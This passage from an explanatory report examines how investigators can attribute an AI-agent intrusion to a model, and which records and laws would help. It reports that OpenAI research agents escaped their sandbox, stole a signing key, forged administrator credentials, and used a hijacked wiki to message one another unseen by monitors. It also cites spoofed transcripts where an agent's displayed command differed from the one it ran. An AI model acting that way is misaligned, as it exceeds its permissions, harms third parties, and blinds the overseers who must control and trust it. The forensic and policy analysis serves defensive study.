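To interpret the 96% match, the investigator measures how often traces from different sources match A at 96% or more. Of A's own held-back traces, 80% do. When the investigator leaves A's predecessor out of the reference set, 60% of the predecessor's traces match A this strongly, which is the best available estimate for A2. The other six models, each left out in turn, average 20%. When all eight models are in the set, only 2% of traces from the seven models other than A match A this strongly.

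The likelihood ratio for A against an unrelated outside system is therefore 0.80/0.20 = 4. Against A2 it is only 0.80/0.60 = 1.3. To get probabilities, the investigator also needs starting estimates based on other evidence, such as who uses each model. The estimates in this table are invented:

| True source | Starting estimate | Chance of this match, known harness | Probability after the match | Chance of this match, unfamiliar harness | Probability after the match |
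|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 80% | 48% | 20% | 29% |
| A2 | 25% | 60% | 36% | 18% | 26% |
| One of the other seven | 20% | 2% | 1% | 15% | 18% |
| Any other system, including unreleased ones | 30% | 20% | 14% | 15% | 26% |

In the known harness, A's probability is 48%, half the classifier's figure. A and A2 together have 85%, so the evidence supports the family much better than either version. The 20% rate for other systems is also uncertain, because nobody outside a developer can measure it for an unreleased model. If the true rate is anywhere from 0% to 80%, A's probability is between 34% and 56%. The second draft reads:

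> We compared the log with traces we collected from eight models (listed in the annex) in one public harness on 2–9 November 2026. Model A fits best. In blind tests, 80% of A's own traces matched A this strongly, as did 60% of traces from a close relative and 20% of traces from unrelated models outside the set. We cannot distinguish A from A2, which we could not sample, and we cannot exclude an unreleased model. We have not identified the operator.

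The investigator then notices tool calls that the public harness never makes. In the tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, changing the harness reduced attribution of browser agents to roughly chance. The investigator records the eight models in two more public harnesses, keeps the original reference set, and gets the rates in the table's fifth column. A's probability is now 29%, barely above the starting estimate of 25%. The final version is shorter:

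> An automated agent probably made these changes. It ran in a harness we do not recognise, and our method is little better than guessing when the harness changes, so we draw no conclusion about the model. We are asking developers to search their records for the account names and times in the annex.

### Which mistakes cost the most?

A wrong public accusation is usually the most damaging single mistake, because it harms an innocent company or person and can end the search while the real source is still active.

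Failing to identify the source does little harm if the system has already stopped, but the harm grows if it is still running. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity after all the monitoring in place had missed it. Waiting a few days usually does less harm than having to retract an accusation, but some records may disappear in that time.

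The required probability should therefore depend on what the investigator plans to do. As in Chow's rule, it comes from weighing two outcomes. If acting brings a benefit b when the suspected system is the source and a harm c when it is not, the minimum probability is c/(b + c).

The ratios below are only illustrations, and a regulator would have to choose its own:

| Action | Harm if wrong : benefit if right | Minimum probability |
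|---|---|---|
| Privately ask a developer to preserve and search its logs | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| Block one agent product from the victim's site for a day | 1 : 3 | 25% |
| Name the system publicly | 10 : 1 | 91% |
| Impose a penalty | 50 : 1 | 98% |

In the hospital supplier's case, even the 29% from the unfamiliar harness justifies a private request to A's developer. Any other developer with at least a 2% chance of being responsible is also worth asking, so an inquiry can reasonably begin with a long list.

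Neither match is strong enough for a public accusation. A penalty should require linkage evidence no matter how high the match score is, because a calculated 98% can depend on a guess about models that nobody could test.

### Which records would have identified OpenAI's agents sooner?

*Confidential queries to developers* would probably have helped most. The victim would give specific items from its log to a trusted body, such as a regulator, which would ask every developer to search for them. Hugging Face's records contained an OpenAI server's name and the agents' storage account. If Hugging Face had extracted these by the time it published its disclosure on 16 July, a query could have produced the match up to four days earlier. To find it, OpenAI would have had to search its research systems as well as its customers' traffic.

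Developers can search large numbers of runs for incidents. According to TechFeed, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents across six runs. A regulator can also contact much of the industry at once. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the European Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that no standard procedure exists for getting evidence from providers.

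Even if every developer answers "no", one of them may still have run the agent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one of them did, and that a search would find the agent 80% of the time if so. After they all answer "no", the chance is still 0.12/(0.12 + 0.40), or 23%. A developer can also lie, and a criminal running an open-weight model privately will never receive the query.

Queries also subject users' logs to searches and reveal victims' secrets to many companies. To protect a stolen credential, the victim can send developers a hash, which is a code calculated from the credential, and they can compare it with hashes of strings in their own logs. This works for long random strings, but someone could guess a short name from its hash.

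*Agent identifiers and signed web requests* would have been less reliable. The operator's server signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. If OpenAI had signed everything leaving its research network, the first outside site its agents contacted could have identified OpenAI as their operator. Hugging Face might not have, because the agents often worked through intermediaries. OpenAI found that the agents opened web pages through a screenshot service and attacked Hugging Face from an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform. Requests from those services wouldn't have carried OpenAI's signature.

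The agents also stole a signing key from OpenAI's package server and forged administrator credentials, so signing keys must be kept where agents can't reach them. Criminals can leave their requests unsigned. A permanent identifier would also let websites track a user's agent across sites. A provider could limit this tracking by changing the identifier for each session and keeping the only record that links it to an account.

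*Separate credentials for each run* would have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face. According to METR, the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. In May and June, when many research workloads shared one credential, separate ones could have shown which run wrote each message on the agents' first message board. They would not have helped with the July board, because agents could write to it without logging in. Agents can also copy each other's credentials, unless each credential works on only one machine. Separate credentials mainly add administrative work, with little loss of privacy.

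*Longer log retention* would help when a victim takes months to notice an attack. It would not have sped up the match, since OpenAI already had the relevant records. The logs also have to be reliable. METR found successful but small-scale spoofing in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where the command an agent appeared to run was not the one it actually ran.

Investigators should still want a second log from the host machine or the network, outside the agent's control. OpenAI is adding such sensors. But a dishonest operator can delete both logs, and keeping them for long exposes users' prompts. One compromise is to delete the text after a month but keep times, destinations and hashes for a year.

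Earlier detection would have helped too. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI would then have known its agents were misbehaving before Hugging Face had an intrusion to investigate.

*Reference samples of unreleased models*, held by an outside evaluator, would have put the main research model in the candidate set. The evaluator could have compared its samples with Hugging Face's log. The match would probably have been weak unless the samples came from a similar harness and task, but even a weak match can justify a private query. The samples would also have remained available after OpenAI withdrew and encrypted the model.

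A developer could defeat this system by lodging nothing, or by training the model further after lodging its samples. Developers also have reason to keep samples secret, since a competitor could train on them. The evaluator should therefore run the comparison itself and release only the result. Developers will sometimes accept outside access. METR's reviewers read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, under an agreement that let OpenAI redact non-public information.

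*Watermarks* would have barely helped Hugging Face, because its evidence was mostly commands and code. They are better suited to cases like the rent emails, and they don't have to identify the user. But someone running an open-weight model can switch off the software that adds them. Developers may want to keep their detection keys secret, because an attacker with the key could test edits until the watermark disappeared.

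### Do incident-reporting laws help when nobody knows the source?

Incident-reporting laws help very little at that stage, because they mainly require developers to report incidents they already know about.

The EU AI Act has two separate reporting duties. One, in Article 55, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. When a serious incident occurs, the model's provider must inform the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI has signed a code of practice that sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm. TNW points out that the Article 55 duty begins only when a model goes on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion never did. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so its smaller role in the intrusion might still have been reportable.

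Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's draft guidance (2025) excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. AI CERTs lists the draft's deadlines as two days for widespread infringements or harm to critical infrastructure, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for other serious outcomes. These deadlines start only after the provider knows about the incident. The Commission originally planned for the rules to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July.

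The amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider built the underlying general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office will receive developers' reports of serious incidents, which could help with attribution if it compared them with victims' evidence.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Jonathan Snow, of the state's emergency services office, told a hearing that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this to the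 law's high threshold for harm and its exclusion of safety evaluations. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

According to O'Melveny, members of the public can also report incidents under SB 53. A victim could therefore file a report without knowing which system caused the incident. State officials may share developers' reports with other agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. So another victim of the same system might never learn that its developer had reported a similar incident.

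New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and Davis Polk notes that this duty covers all frontier developers, including smaller ones. The public can also report incidents. According to IRMI, a report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. A victim who doesn't know the source may be unable to say whether internal use was involved, and the required contents don't include the hostnames, account names or log entries that could identify the system.

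OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, so even a strict reporting deadline that started only when OpenAI knew of its involvement would not have required a report in the first week after the attack. A more useful law would make the regulator circulate the technical details in a victim's report and give developers a few days to search their logs. It could also adopt the Commission's position, as act legal describes it, that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.
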